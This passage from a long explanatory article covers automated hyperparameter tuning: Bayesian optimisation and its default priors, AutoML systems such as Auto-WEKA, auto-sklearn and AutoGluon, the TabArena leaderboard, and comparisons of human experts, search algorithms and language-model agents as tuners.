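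In their experiments, averaging beat the single best fit on a standard test function and on a model that sorts Wikipedia articles into topics. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of a single length scale, but people still have to write a prior, a statement of which kernel settings are plausible before any trial. Most software doesn't average. In *PFNs4BO*, Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the extra computation, and note that researchers had shown a decade earlier that averaging gives stronger results.

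### Trials that cost different amounts

Expected improvement ignores training time, but a large network can take many times longer to train than a small one. Snoek and colleagues proposed using expected improvement per second instead. The program fits a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the training times, predicts how long each candidate would take, and divides the candidate's expected improvement by that time. In the worked example, B's lead over A is so small that this rule would pick A if B took even 10 per cent longer to train.

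They tried it on the DNA task, where one of the three hyperparameters was how precisely training has to converge before it stops. The search tried loose settings early on, because those trials finished sooner, while it explored the other two hyperparameters. It needed more trials than plain expected improvement but found good configurations in less time.

*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* describes the general form, expected improvement per unit of cost, as the most popular rule of this kind. It has worked well on many practical problems, but when every trial costs the same, dividing by cost doesn't change how configurations rank, so the rule picks the same one whether a trial costs a penny or a thousand pounds. One might expect a sensible rule to take fewer risks when trials are expensive. Somebody also has to decide whether to measure cost in, say, time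 or money, and that choice will sometimes change which configuration the rule picks.

Running trials in parallel raises a related problem, because the plain rule would send the same configuration to every free machine. Snoek and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the results that the surrogate predicts for unfinished trials. Google's service uses a simpler method. When it computes the standard deviations, it enters a dummy result for each unfinished trial, so nearby configurations look less uncertain and are less likely to be chosen. The order in which trials finish can depend on how busy the machines are, so running a parallel search twice with the same random seed may not give the same list of configurations.

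### Default priors that specialists keep changing

When there are few trials, the estimate of a length scale depends heavily on its prior. Most users never see this prior, because the software sets it. Hvarfner and colleagues list it among the "hidden design choices" of Bayesian optimisation. In 2024 they showed that a widely used default had been hurting the method's performance.

Programs usually rescale each hyperparameter to run from 0 to 1. The typical distance between two random configurations then grows in proportion to the square root of the number of hyperparameters. With a squared exponential kernel and every length scale at 0.5, a typical pair has a correlation of about 0.37 when there are three hyperparameters and about 0.0003 when there are 24, so with 24, past trials give almost no information about the rest of the space. Hvarfner and colleagues calculated that even 5,000 trials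 would leave such a surrogate hardly distinguishable from one that treats all configurations as unrelated. Expected improvement then keeps picking points right next to the best one so far.

Researchers had long blamed this kind of failure on the large number of dimensions, and had built many specialised methods to get around it. Hvarfner and colleagues just made the prior's length scales grow with the square root of the number of hyperparameters, and fixed the kernel's amplitude instead of estimating it. They compared this with the older default on a standard test function and four simulated control problems, such as landing a spacecraft, with between 6 and 32 settings each. The new version was substantially better on four of the five tasks and at least as good on the other. On larger problems, it often beat the specialised methods too.

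The source code of BoTorch, an open-source library from Meta for Bayesian optimisation, now contains both versions of the prior as fixed numbers. Under the older prior, the most likely length scale is 0.33 for any number of hyperparameters. Under the newer one, it is 0.41 for four hyperparameters and 2.05 for a hundred. Someone tuning four hyperparameters would therefore see little change in the typical value, though the newer prior allows a much wider range. The newer version returns to the squared exponential kernel, which Snoek and colleagues found too restrictive in 2012, unless the user asks for Matérn.

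More recently, Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026) also question the newer default. In *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, they ask whether a surrogate should estimate a separate length scale for each hyperparameter at all. They prove that the trials inform the length scales only through the rescaled distances between pairs of configurations. Ten starting trials make 45 pairs, so with more than 45 hyperparameters, the length scales can change in some directions without making the observed scores any more or less probable. Only the prior then distinguishes between these length scales, even though they can give different predictions for untried configurations and so lead to a different next trial.

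Tang and colleagues tested one shared length scale on artificial problems with 100 settings, each of which had its own length scale, so the shared version was wrong by design. It still found lower values than separate ones over 1,000 trials, except when the true length scales differed very strongly. On six realistic problems, the shared length scale did better on four, but separate length scales did slightly better on the one that involved tuning a machine learning model, which had 388 settings. The proof is less informative about ordinary searches with three to five hyperparameters, since four trials already make six pairs, though Tang and colleagues show that the length scales can remain poorly determined even then.

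*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes smoothness to its extreme by using a modified linear kernel, which gives a very simple model close to ordinary linear regression. Standard references advise against such kernels because objectives are often complicated. Because specialists disagree this much about which assumptions to build in, a default setting is better seen as a best guess from its time than as a neutral starting point.

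### Networks that replace the Gaussian process

Müller and colleagues avoid fitting kernel settings during the search by training a neural network beforehand. They generate many artificial datasets from a chosen prior, hide some of the results in each, and train the network to predict the hidden results from the others. During a real search, the network takes in the trials so far and predicts results for new configurations in a single pass, with no further training. *α-PFN* (2026) cites a proof that a network trained this way approximates the correct Bayesian prediction for whatever prior generated the data. If the prior draws its length scales at random, the network's predictions therefore roughly average over those length scales, which is usually too slow to do during a search.

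People still choose the prior. Müller and colleagues built one that imitates HEBO, a Gaussian-process optimiser that had won a competition. They generate each artificial problem by drawing length scales, an amplitude and a noise level at random and using them in a Matérn kernel. They also made a version in which 30 per cent of the hyperparameters have no effect, because real search spaces often contain irrelevant ones, and this helped most on large search spaces. The 30 per cent is a human estimate of how much of a typical search space is irrelevant, an assumption that would be hard to build into an ordinary Gaussian process.

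Some newer networks don't use an acquisition function either, so their users don't have to choose between expected improvement and a lower confidence bound. In *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling* (2025), the network takes in the trials so far and directly proposes a configuration that could plausibly be the best. The network in *IQS-BO* (October 2026) learns to choose the next trial from a set of candidates.

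But both networks learn from artificial problems drawn from a prior. One of the two priors used to train *IQS-BO* is Müller and colleagues' imitation of HEBO, with the same settings as in their released model. A network from 2026 thus carries assumptions that people made for an optimiser several years older, but it has no explicit kernel or length scale to inspect. Someone who distrusts BoTorch's defaults can change two numbers in a file, whereas changing the assumptions in a pre-trained network means generating new data and training it again.

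### Who tunes the tuner?

The optimiser settings, sometimes called hyper-hyperparameters, therefore include the number of starting trials, the kernel, the priors and the acquisition function. Song and colleagues list many more for Vizier, a Google service that has tuned more than 70 million objectives inside the company. Vizier converts scores worse than the median to a standard distribution, so that a few disastrous trials don't distort the surrogate. It stretches the differences between good scores, using a constant that its designers set to 1.5. If a trial fails outright, Vizier gives it a score worse than the worst real score by half the difference between the best and the worst.

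Some settings correct for the effects of others. With the constant $\kappa$ at 1.8, the plain rule would spend many of its early trials in the corners of the search space, because corners are furthest from any past trial and so have the largest standard deviations. The designers therefore limit the search at first to points within 0.2 of a past trial, on the scale from 0 to 1, and relax the limit as the search proceeds. Song and colleagues say the parts "co-evolved" over the years and are now close to a local optimum. That process sounds a lot like hand-tuning as Hutter and colleagues described it.

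Lindauer, Feurer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Assessing the Impact of Bayesian Optimization's Own Hyperparameters*, measured how much an optimiser's own settings matter by using another optimiser to tune them. They tested three types of surrogate, each with 15 to 24 settings, on three families of problems: artificial functions, classical classifiers and small neural networks. Tuning the optimiser separately for each problem gave substantially better results than the defaults, which came from well-known tools, for every combination of surrogate and problem family. A fairer test is to tune on all but one of the problems in a family and then try the settings on the one left out. In that test, the gain was statistically significant for five of the nine combinations.

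On the artificial functions, fewer than six settings accounted for the improvement. For Gaussian processes, the choice of kernel and the limits on the length scales mattered most. Tuning also slightly changed the ranking of the three types of surrogate, so comparisons between optimisers, like those between any other methods, can mislead when the methods are unequally tuned. The study was possible only because its problems were stand-ins that took little computation and had known best possible scores. Someone whose trials take two hours each can't run thousands of searches to tune the search program, so they have to rely on settings that somebody else chose.

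*No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) says that Bayesian optimisation moves the tuning problem "one level up". The theoretical guarantees that the search will find the best configuration hold only if the kernel settings are known in advance, and programs that estimate them during the search can get stuck. The paper proposes widening the range of functions the surrogate allows as the search goes on, which restores a guarantee even when the right settings are unknown.

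Moving the choice up a level makes it harder to favour a particular model. A hand-tuner makes new judgements for every model, often knowing which one they would like to win. The designers of Vizier chose 1.8 once, for millions of searches they knew nothing about, so they could hardly have chosen it to help one team's model. This works only if the same settings suit many different problems, and the evidence on that is fairly encouraging. Lindauer and colleagues found that settings tuned on one family of problems usually still beat the defaults on another, though they were often significantly worse than settings tuned on the right family. It also depends on users leaving the settings alone, or at least reporting any changes, and Lindauer and colleagues note that most papers on Bayesian optimisation don't report how much the optimiser's own settings affect the results.

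## How is a whole model chosen automatically?

Bayesian optimisation as Snoek and colleagues used it tunes one learning algorithm, which a person must choose first. This choice matters a great deal. In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) trained the 39 classifiers in WEKA, an open-source machine learning package, on 21 datasets with default settings. On one dataset, the best classifier misclassified 4.93 per cent of cases and the worst 99.24 per cent. Every classifier was at least 22 per cent worse than the best on at least one dataset. Many users choose an algorithm by reputation or because it appeals to them, so Thornton and colleagues built a program that chooses the algorithm and its hyperparameters together.

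### One search space for many algorithms

They called the task combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of candidate algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the search space of the $j$-th algorithm, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on one validation part. The formula minimizes the ordinary cross-validation error, over $k$ splits, of algorithm $A^{(j)}$ with configuration $\lambda$. The only change from tuning a single algorithm is that the formula also minimizes over the list of algorithms.

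Thornton and colleagues turn this back into an ordinary tuning problem by treating the choice among $n$ algorithms as one more hyperparameter, $\lambda_r$:

$$\Lambda = \Lambda^{(1)} \cup \dots \cup \Lambda^{(n)} \cup \{\lambda_r\}$$

Most of the other hyperparameters then become conditional hyperparameters, which exist only when another hyperparameter has a certain value. For example, the list might contain logistic regression, which has a regularisation strength, and a decision tree, which has a maximum depth. If the search sets $\lambda_r$ to the tree, it has to choose a depth but not a regularisation strength.

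These conditions can nest. Auto-WEKA first chooses between a single classifier and a method that combines several. If it combines several, it chooses how to combine them, then which classifiers to include, and then the hyperparameters of each. The full space has 786 hyperparameters. Even if each had at most ten values, there would be more than $10^{47}$ configurations.

Auto-WEKA includes every WEKA classifier, so WEKA's developers in effect wrote its list of algorithms. Thornton and colleagues added the hyperparameters' ranges and scales, such as a logarithmic scale for a regularisation penalty and an even scale for the depth of a tree. They gave each classifier 3 gigabytes of memory, a limit they call "somewhat arbitrary", and scored any classifier that exceeded it as wrong on every case.

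### SMAC: a forest as the surrogate

Gaussian processes handle such spaces badly because it is hard to define the distance between a decision tree of depth five and a logistic regression with regularization strength 0.01. Auto-WEKA has two versions, each with a surrogate model that avoids this problem.

The first, SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration), uses a random forest trained on past trials to predict a configuration's validation error. Each tree splits the trials by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hyperparameter is active. A tree can therefore separate the logistic regression trials from the decision tree trials, then split only the decision tree trials by depth. SMAC fills in a default value for every inactive hyperparameter.

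SMAC uses the mean of the trees' predictions as the predicted error and their spread as the standard deviation. If four trees predict errors of 0.08, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.16, the predicted error is 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.04. SMAC puts these two values into the usual formula for expected improvement. The spread is a rougher measure of uncertainty than a Gaussian process gives, because the trees may all make similar predictions in a region with no trials. SMAC also draws every second configuration at random, in case the surrogate is misleading.

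SMAC also saves time on cross-validation. It scores a new configuration on one fold (one of the equal parts of the data) and compares it with the best so far on the same fold. If the new one does worse, SMAC drops it; otherwise, SMAC tries it on more folds. With ten folds, a poor configuration may need only one training run instead of ten, but SMAC can also drop a good configuration that happens to do badly on its first fold.

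### TPE: one density for good trials, another for the rest

The second version uses the tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, which Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues invented in 2011. A random forest predicts the error of a given configuration. TPE works in the opposite direction and estimates which configurations tend to go with low errors. It sets a threshold $\beta$ so that a share $\gamma$ of the past trials have an error $y$ below it. It then fits two probability densities, which Franceschi and colleagues write as

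$$l(\lambda) = p(\lambda \mid y < \beta), \qquad g(\lambda) = p(\lambda \mid y \ge \beta)$$

To build $l$, TPE puts a small bell curve on each value that a good trial used and adds the curves up. It builds $g$ from the remaining trials in the same way. Then it draws a batch of candidates from $l$ and runs the one with the highest ratio $l/g$. Bayes' rule explains why the ratio is a sensible guide:

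$$P(y < \beta \mid \lambda) = \frac{\gamma\, l(\lambda)}{\gamma\, l(\lambda) + (1-\gamma)\, g(\lambda)}$$

This is the chance that a trial with configuration $\lambda$ lands in the good group, and it rises with $l/g$. If $\gamma$ is 0.15 and the two densities are equal at $\lambda$, the chance is 15 per cent. If $l$ is four times as high as $g$, it is 41 per cent. TPE therefore maximises a probability of improvement, measured against the threshold instead of the best error so far. Its inventors described the rule as expected improvement, but *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) explains that the two rules pick the same configuration under TPE's assumptions, and that TPE therefore tends to search close to its past successes.

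TPE handles conditional hyperparameters easily. It keeps a separate pair of densities for each hyperparameter and updates them only with trials in which that hyperparameter was active. But because the densities are separate, the original TPE cannot represent combinations, such as a high learning rate that works well only with strong regularisation. Newer versions can fit several hyperparameters jointly.

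Someone has to decide how many trials count as good. The 2011 rule was the best 15 per cent, which is 60 trials out of 400. In 2012 Bergstra and colleagues changed it to the best $\sqrt{T}/4$ of $T$ trials, which is 5 out of 400. They also began each search with 50 random trials, gave full weight to the latest 25, and reduced the weight of older trials linearly. They admitted choosing these settings by hand.

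These numbers can matter a lot. Watanabe ran TPE with both rules on an artificial function whose best point he knew. The search reached the best region after about 500 trials with the fixed 15 per cent, and after about 100 with the square-root rule. A smaller good group makes TPE explore more, partly because a few bad trials nearby can cancel a narrow peak in $l$. One artificial function is weak evidence for preferring either rule in general, but a search limited to 200 trials would have found the region only with the square-root rule. TPE is a standard method in Hyperopt and Optuna, two popular tuning libraries, yet according to Watanabe nobody had previously explained what each of its settings does.

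Thornton and colleagues left SMAC and TPE at their default settings. They thought tuning these settings might bring small gains but would have required a further split of the data to guard against overfitting. For each dataset, they gave Auto-WEKA four parallel runs of 30 hours. They compared it with a random search over grids of settings for WEKA's 27 basic classifiers, which used 400 processor hours on average. Auto-WEKA had lower cross-validation error on 20 of the 21 datasets and lower test error on 15, with three ties. The SMAC version beat the TPE version on 19 datasets in cross-validation error, but on only 12 in test error.

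### Starting from what worked before

A search over hundreds of hyperparameters starts slowly because early trials seldom combine a suitable algorithm with suitable settings. People who tune by hand have an advantage because they remember what worked on similar data. In 2015, Feurer, Klein and colleagues introduced auto-sklearn, a system that similarly uses results from earlier datasets, in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*. It chooses among 15 classifiers from the Python library scikit-learn and decides how to prepare the data. The researchers picked SMAC for the search because it had done better than TPE in Auto-WEKA.

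Auto-sklearn comes with the best configurations that SMAC found in 24-hour runs on each of 140 public datasets. It also stores 38 numbers describing each dataset, such as its size, its number of classes and how skewed its columns are. When a user supplies a new dataset, auto-sklearn computes the same 38 numbers, finds the 25 most similar stored datasets, and tries their configurations before starting Bayesian optimisation.

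Auto-sklearn also uses models that an ordinary search throws away. It starts with an empty ensemble, adds whichever trained model most improves the ensemble's validation score, and repeats this 50 times. It may add the same model more than once, so a model it picks 10 times gets a fifth of the vote. In a test that left out a dataset's own stored result when searching on that dataset, the ensemble and the stored configurations both improved the system. The stored configurations helped most at the beginning of the search.

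People chose auto-sklearn's 15 classifiers. Auto-sklearn has 110 hyperparameters against Auto-WEKA's 786, mainly because Feurer and colleagues left out the methods that wrap other classifiers and built ensembles afterwards instead. Without the stored configurations and the ensembles, auto-sklearn beat Auto-WEKA on six of the 21 datasets, tied on twelve and lost on three. On those three, more than half of Auto-WEKA's runs chose a kind of pruned tree that scikit-learn did not offer, so auto-sklearn could not have found it.

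### Stopping poor trials early

Many bad configurations look bad soon after training starts. Successive halving takes advantage of this by training many configurations briefly, dropping the worst and training the rest for longer. In an example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), 81 configurations each get one unit of training, such as one pass through the data. The best 27 then get 3 units each, the best 9 get 9, the best 3 get 27, and the last one gets 81. Every round takes 81 units, so the five rounds take 405, as much as training five configurations in full.

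Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, point out a difficulty. For a fixed amount of computing, the user has to choose between many short trials and a few long ones, and usually cannot know how soon good configurations show their quality. Hyperband runs successive halving several times with different compromises. In the same example there are five runs, which begin like this:

| Configurations at the start | Training each gets before the first cut |
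|---|---|
| 81 | 1 unit |
| 34 | 3 units |
| 15 | 9 units |
| 8 | 27 units |
| 5 | 81 units, with no cut |

People using Hyperband still set the maximum training for one configuration and the share of configurations kept after each round. They also choose the unit for that maximum, which could be passes through the data, examples or input columns. Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisers on a range of problems.

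Hyperband draws its configurations at random, however, and as *DEHB* (2021) notes, it can fall behind Bayesian optimisation in longer searches because it doesn't use the results of earlier trials. *BOHB* (2018) combines the two methods by keeping Hyperband's schedule but replacing most random draws with proposals from densities like TPE's. According to *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), BOHB works well only if short runs are representative of full ones, and can otherwise be slower than plain Bayesian optimisation. That condition is harder to meet when the candidates are different algorithms. A method that learns quickly and then levels off will look better after one unit than a slower method that would have overtaken it, so the schedule drops the slower one.

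### Who chose the list and the earlier datasets?

In *Auto-Sklearn 2.0*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2020) rebuilt auto-sklearn after it failed on one track of a competition because computing the descriptions of a dataset took too long. They replaced the search for similar datasets with a portfolio, a fixed list of 32 configurations that the program tries on every new dataset before Bayesian optimisation begins.

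The portfolio comes from long searches on 208 earlier datasets. The winning configuration from each search was tested on all the other datasets. The first configuration in the portfolio is the one with the lowest average error. Each later one is the configuration that most improves the result when the program may use the best of those chosen so far. This procedure provably closes at least 63 per cent of the gap between the worst possible score and the score of the best portfolio of the same size. The proof covers only the earlier datasets, so the portfolio suits a new dataset only if that dataset resembles them.

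Feurer and colleagues took the 208 datasets from OpenML, a public repository to which anyone can upload data. They dropped datasets that had fewer than 500 examples, contained dates or text, or were artificial, and they removed some near-duplicates. They excluded dates and text because their 39 test datasets had none. Even so, several of the 39 fell outside the range that the 208 covered.

They also kept only algorithms that train in repeated steps, so that successive halving could use one measure of training time for all of them. They removed the preprocessing that selects or transforms input columns. The results below are average errors on the 39 test datasets, rescaled so that datasets are comparable.

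| System | After 10 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original auto-sklearn, full list of algorithms | 16.21 | 7.17 |
| Original auto-sklearn, shortened list | 5.29 | 3.98 |
| Shortened list, portfolio and successive halving | 4.11 | 3.19 |
| Shortened list and portfolio, no successive halving | 3.70 | 3.08 |

After ten minutes of search, shortening the list of algorithms accounts for about nine tenths of the gain from the first row to the third, and after an hour, about eight tenths. The longer list also contained good models, but the search ran out of time before finding them. So the largest improvement came from people who knew which algorithms to leave out. The portfolio also helped, but Feurer and colleagues call the evidence on successive halving inconclusive.

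Feurer and colleagues concede that their system still left users with decisions, such as whether to use cross-validation or a single holdout, and say that AutoML systems "suffer from a similar problem as they are trying to solve". With ten minutes to search, ten-fold cross-validation was the best scheme on one dataset and among the worst on another. The final version of auto-sklearn 2.0 therefore uses the earlier datasets to learn which scheme to choose. The user has one less decision to make, but the result depends even more on which datasets they collected.

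### Which systems lead now?

AutoGluon, an open-source system that began at Amazon, relies less on search. According to *Winning by Peeking* (2026), it fits a fixed portfolio of strong models, stacks them (trains further models on their predictions) and combines the results. The paper also warns that comparisons of AutoML systems under short time limits can mislead when nobody enforces the limits or when a system uses the test data to choose its model.

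TabArena, the main leaderboard for tabular data, launched with 16 types of model and 51 datasets (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). It ranks models by Elo, a rating from pairwise comparisons in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. Erickson and colleagues tuned most of the models with 200 random configurations each. In 2025 a simulated ensemble of all the models got the best result, beating every individual model and the then-current version of AutoGluon.

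The ranking of single models depended on how the maintainers used the tuning results. When they kept only the best configuration of each model, CatBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, ranked first. Two neural networks and another tree method overtook it when the maintainers combined several configurations of each model.

AutoGluon has improved quickly since. AutoGluon 1.4, from 2025, gained 290 points on TabArena, and *Version 1.5.0* beat 1.4 in 85 per cent of comparisons. The release notes for *Version 1.6.0*, from 2026, rank it first on a smaller edition of TabArena with 1,821 points. The best neural network that relied on tuning and ensembling scored 1,480. AutoGluon trained in 159 seconds and the tuned network in almost nine hours, largely because AutoGluon now includes networks already trained on many other tables.

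The version with 1,821 points includes one such network, TabPFN-3, whose licence requires companies to pay for commercial use. AutoGluon's recommended version for machines with a graphics processor is the same portfolio without TabPFN-3, and scores 1,745. The maintainers left TabPFN-3 out because of its licence, which validation scores don't measure, although they knew it would improve accuracy.

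By October 2026 a single pre-trained network had taken first place on TabArena. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest of its three networks leads the ranking even when AutoML systems are included, without any tuning on the new table. It is only 10 points ahead of the runner-up, LimiX-2, and won 49 per cent of direct comparisons between the two, so they are effectively level. The best tuned and ensembled trees and neural networks are more than 300 points behind.

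People also chose the datasets behind these rankings. Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 and kept 51, using criteria that they say involve "subjective judgment and human interpretation", such as whether a dataset represents a real prediction task. They set the search ranges for many of the models in discussion with the models' developers. This protects a model from careless tuning by people who don't know it well, but it also gives its developers a say in how others test it.

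Several of TabArena's authors develop AutoGluon or models on the leaderboard. One of them, David Holzmüller, is also an author of Kumo Tabular, and Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN-3, now helps fund AutoGluon. TabArena declares its authors' interests and publishes their notes on the datasets, so outsiders can at least challenge the inclusion or rejection of a dataset.

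## Who tunes better: people, search algorithms or AI agents?

Replacing hand-tuning with a program makes sense only if the program finds configurations about as good as a skilled person would. In 2012 two teams reported that programs had done so on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them kept for testing.

### Experts against programs in 2012

Alex Krizhevsky had tuned a three-layer image network by hand to a test error of 18 per cent, which matched the best published result for models trained only on the original photographs. Snoek and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to set nine of the network's hyperparameters: the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, four regularisation strengths, and three settings for a step that rescales the network's internal signals. The best configuration had a test error of 14.98 per cent. That is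 about 300 fewer mistakes on the test photographs, too many to be explained by which photographs happened to be in the test set. The configuration was also quite different from Krizhevsky's, with a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

Snoek and colleagues don't say how many configurations Krizhevsky had tried, so it's unclear how fair the comparison was. They also started from his design, searching nine settings of a network that he had already made work. The experiment therefore shows that a program could improve on an expert's finished work, but not which of the two would do better from the same starting point with the same number of trials.

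In another experiment, on a model that sorts Wikipedia articles into topics, Snoek and colleagues knew how much computation the competing method had used. The model's inventors had chosen three hyperparameters with a grid of 288 configurations, each taking five to ten hours to train, or 60 to 120 days of processor time in all. Snoek's team repeated the grid search, then let Bayesian optimisation pick any values within the same ranges. It found a significantly better configuration in a fraction of the trials. But the comparison was with a grid, so we can't infer from it how Bayesian optimisation compares with human judgement.

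Bergstra and colleagues compared three ways of tuning on CIFAR-10. The expert result came from Adam Coates and Andrew Ng, who had tuned a simple one-layer system by hand.

| Method | Configurations tried | Test accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuning by Coates and Ng | not stated | 79.1 ± 0.8 |
| TPE | 800 | 78.8 ± 0.8 |
| Random search | 2,000 | 76.6 ± 0.8 |

The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals, so TPE and the experts were level, and random search was clearly behind. TPE ended with a configuration very similar to the one Coates and Ng had found. It ran for a day on six graphics processors, or 144 processor-hours, but nobody recorded the equivalent number for the experts. The experts' effort is also harder to count, because part of it went into working out which processing steps were worth using. Bergstra and colleagues built those steps into their search space, so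 TPE benefited from that work.

Bergstra and colleagues also compared TPE with random search on face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. TPE found a better configuration in 200 trials than random search did in 2,000, and its final test accuracy was 84.5 per cent against 79.2. The gap is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Pinto and Cox had earlier reached 84.1 per cent with a random search of 15,000 trials on a similar search space, so random search could nearly match TPE with many more trials. Bergstra and colleagues had also adjusted TPE's own settings by hand on these photographs. A fairer test is their third dataset, photographs of 83 celebrities, where they made no such adjustments. TPE reached 86.5 per cent there, against 81.0 for random search and 85.2 for the best earlier result.

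### The 2020 competition

In a comparison on only two or three datasets, a tuning program can win because it happens to suit those problems. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* analyses a much larger test, a 2020 competition to build the best general-purpose tuning program. The organisers combined six types of model, five datasets and two measures of error into 60 tuning problems that the entrants never saw. Each program had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight.

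The scores use a scale on which a single random guess gets 0 on average and finding the best known configuration every time gets 100. Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and all of the top 20 used some kind of surrogate model.

| Program | Score | Random trials needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| HEBO (the winner, from Huawei) | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| TuRBO, the best existing package with default settings | 88.9 | 2,756 |
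| Hyperopt, which uses TPE | 82.4 | 477 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |

The winner was therefore about 121 times as efficient as random search. The difference in result quality is less dramatic, because random search had already covered three quarters of the distance after 128 trials and improves very slowly after that. The organisers reran the top 20 programs 100 times to check that the ranking wasn't due to luck. Still, this is strong evidence that Bayesian optimisation beats random search when trials are limited.

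The competition had no human tuners, so it is not evidence about how well people tune. The organisers chose the ranges and scales for every hyperparameter and required the programs to run without human intervention. They also scored the programs on validation performance, so the results don't show how much of each gain would carry over to new data. Before the final, entrants had three months to submit programs and see their scores on a separate set of hidden problems, and many of the successful teams used those scores to tune their programs' own settings.

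The organisers hid the hyperparameters' names in the final, so each program received "P1" instead of "learning rate". Afterwards they ran every program again with the names visible. Four teams improved a lot, because their programs could start from configurations that had worked on problems with the same hyperparameter names. Knowing a hyperparameter's name can save many trials if one also knows which settings usually work.

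### Language models as tuners

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, including research papers, code and forum posts about training models. These documents contain a lot of information about learning rates that a Gaussian process doesn't have. One early program, LLAMBO, gives a language model a table of past trials and prompts it to suggest a promising configuration. LLMTuna, released with *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), can also give the model the training code and notes on how the hyperparameters behave.

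An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, read their output and decide what to do next without waiting for a person. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent tries to improve a small language model by repeatedly editing the model's training code. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine tuning methods on this task.

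Each trial trained the small model for five minutes. Each method had 24 hours of training on one graphics processor, not counting the time the language models took to respond, and was run three times with different random seeds. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's starting configuration scored about 0.991.

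Four of the nine methods were conventional searches: TPE, SMAC, random search and CMA-ES. CMA-ES samples configurations from a normal distribution, which it shifts and reshapes towards those that do well. Another four methods relied on a language model. Three of these could only set a fixed set of 14 hyperparameters, like the conventional searches, while the fourth could rewrite any of the training code. Ferreira and colleagues invented the ninth method, Centaur, which runs CMA-ES but lets a language model see the state of the search and replace CMA-ES's proposal in 30 per cent of the trials.

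Three runs are few, so differences between methods may be due to luck. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ across their three runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}$$

With so few runs, luck is a plausible explanation for any gap smaller than three or four standard errors. The last column applies this test to each method's gap from TPE. The "27B" model is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest models available when Ferreira and colleagues ran the tests.

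| Method | Bits per byte (± standard deviation) | Gap from TPE, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 2.2 better |
| Centaur with 27B model | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 0.4 better |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | |
| Code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 0.1 worse |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 0.6 worse |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 0.7 worse |
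| Code-editing agent with 27B model | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 1.6 worse |
| LLAMBO, as first published, with 27B model | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 3.6 worse |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 6.4 worse |
| LLAMBO, library version, with 27B model | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 8.8 worse |
| Agent limited to 14 hyperparameters, with 27B model | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 12.3 worse |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that conventional methods consistently beat language models within a fixed search space. The bottom of the table supports this, at least for the open model they used. The limited agent hardly improved on Karpathy's starting point. Its steps were about a seventh as long as TPE's, and it stayed in one narrow region.

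The results for code-editing agents are much less clear. With Opus 4.6, the agent matched TPE. The 27B agent did worse, but by no more than chance could produce over three runs. However, Ferreira and colleagues note that conventional methods reached a similar score about four times faster. The agent's task was also different, because it could change the model's design as well as its 14 settings.

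The hybrid's lead over TPE is suggestive, but a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten if the two methods were equal. The hybrid also has its own setting, the share of trials given to the language model. With a share of 10 per cent instead of 30, a model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.9744, almost as good as Opus 4.6 at 30 per cent. With a share of 80 per cent, the 27B hybrid scored 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. These tests had only two runs each, but they suggest that a person's choice of share can matter as much as the choice of language model.

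Ferreira and colleagues wrote a script "to reduce human priors" in the search space. It collected the hyperparameters by picking out the constants with capitalised names in Karpathy's code. But Karpathy had decided which quantities to write as capitalised constants, so the search space still depended on his choices. The team then set the ranges by hand, and all of Karpathy's starting values lie within them.

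### Do agents learn from their trials?

A tuner can do well because it knows a lot beforehand or because it learns from each trial. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) separated the two in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. In their main task, an agent had to find the genes that most affect some property of a cell, such as how much of an immune signal it produces. It picked 128 genes out of more than 18,000 in each of five rounds. After each round, one version of the agent saw the true results and another saw shuffled results, in which each gene came with some other gene's outcome.

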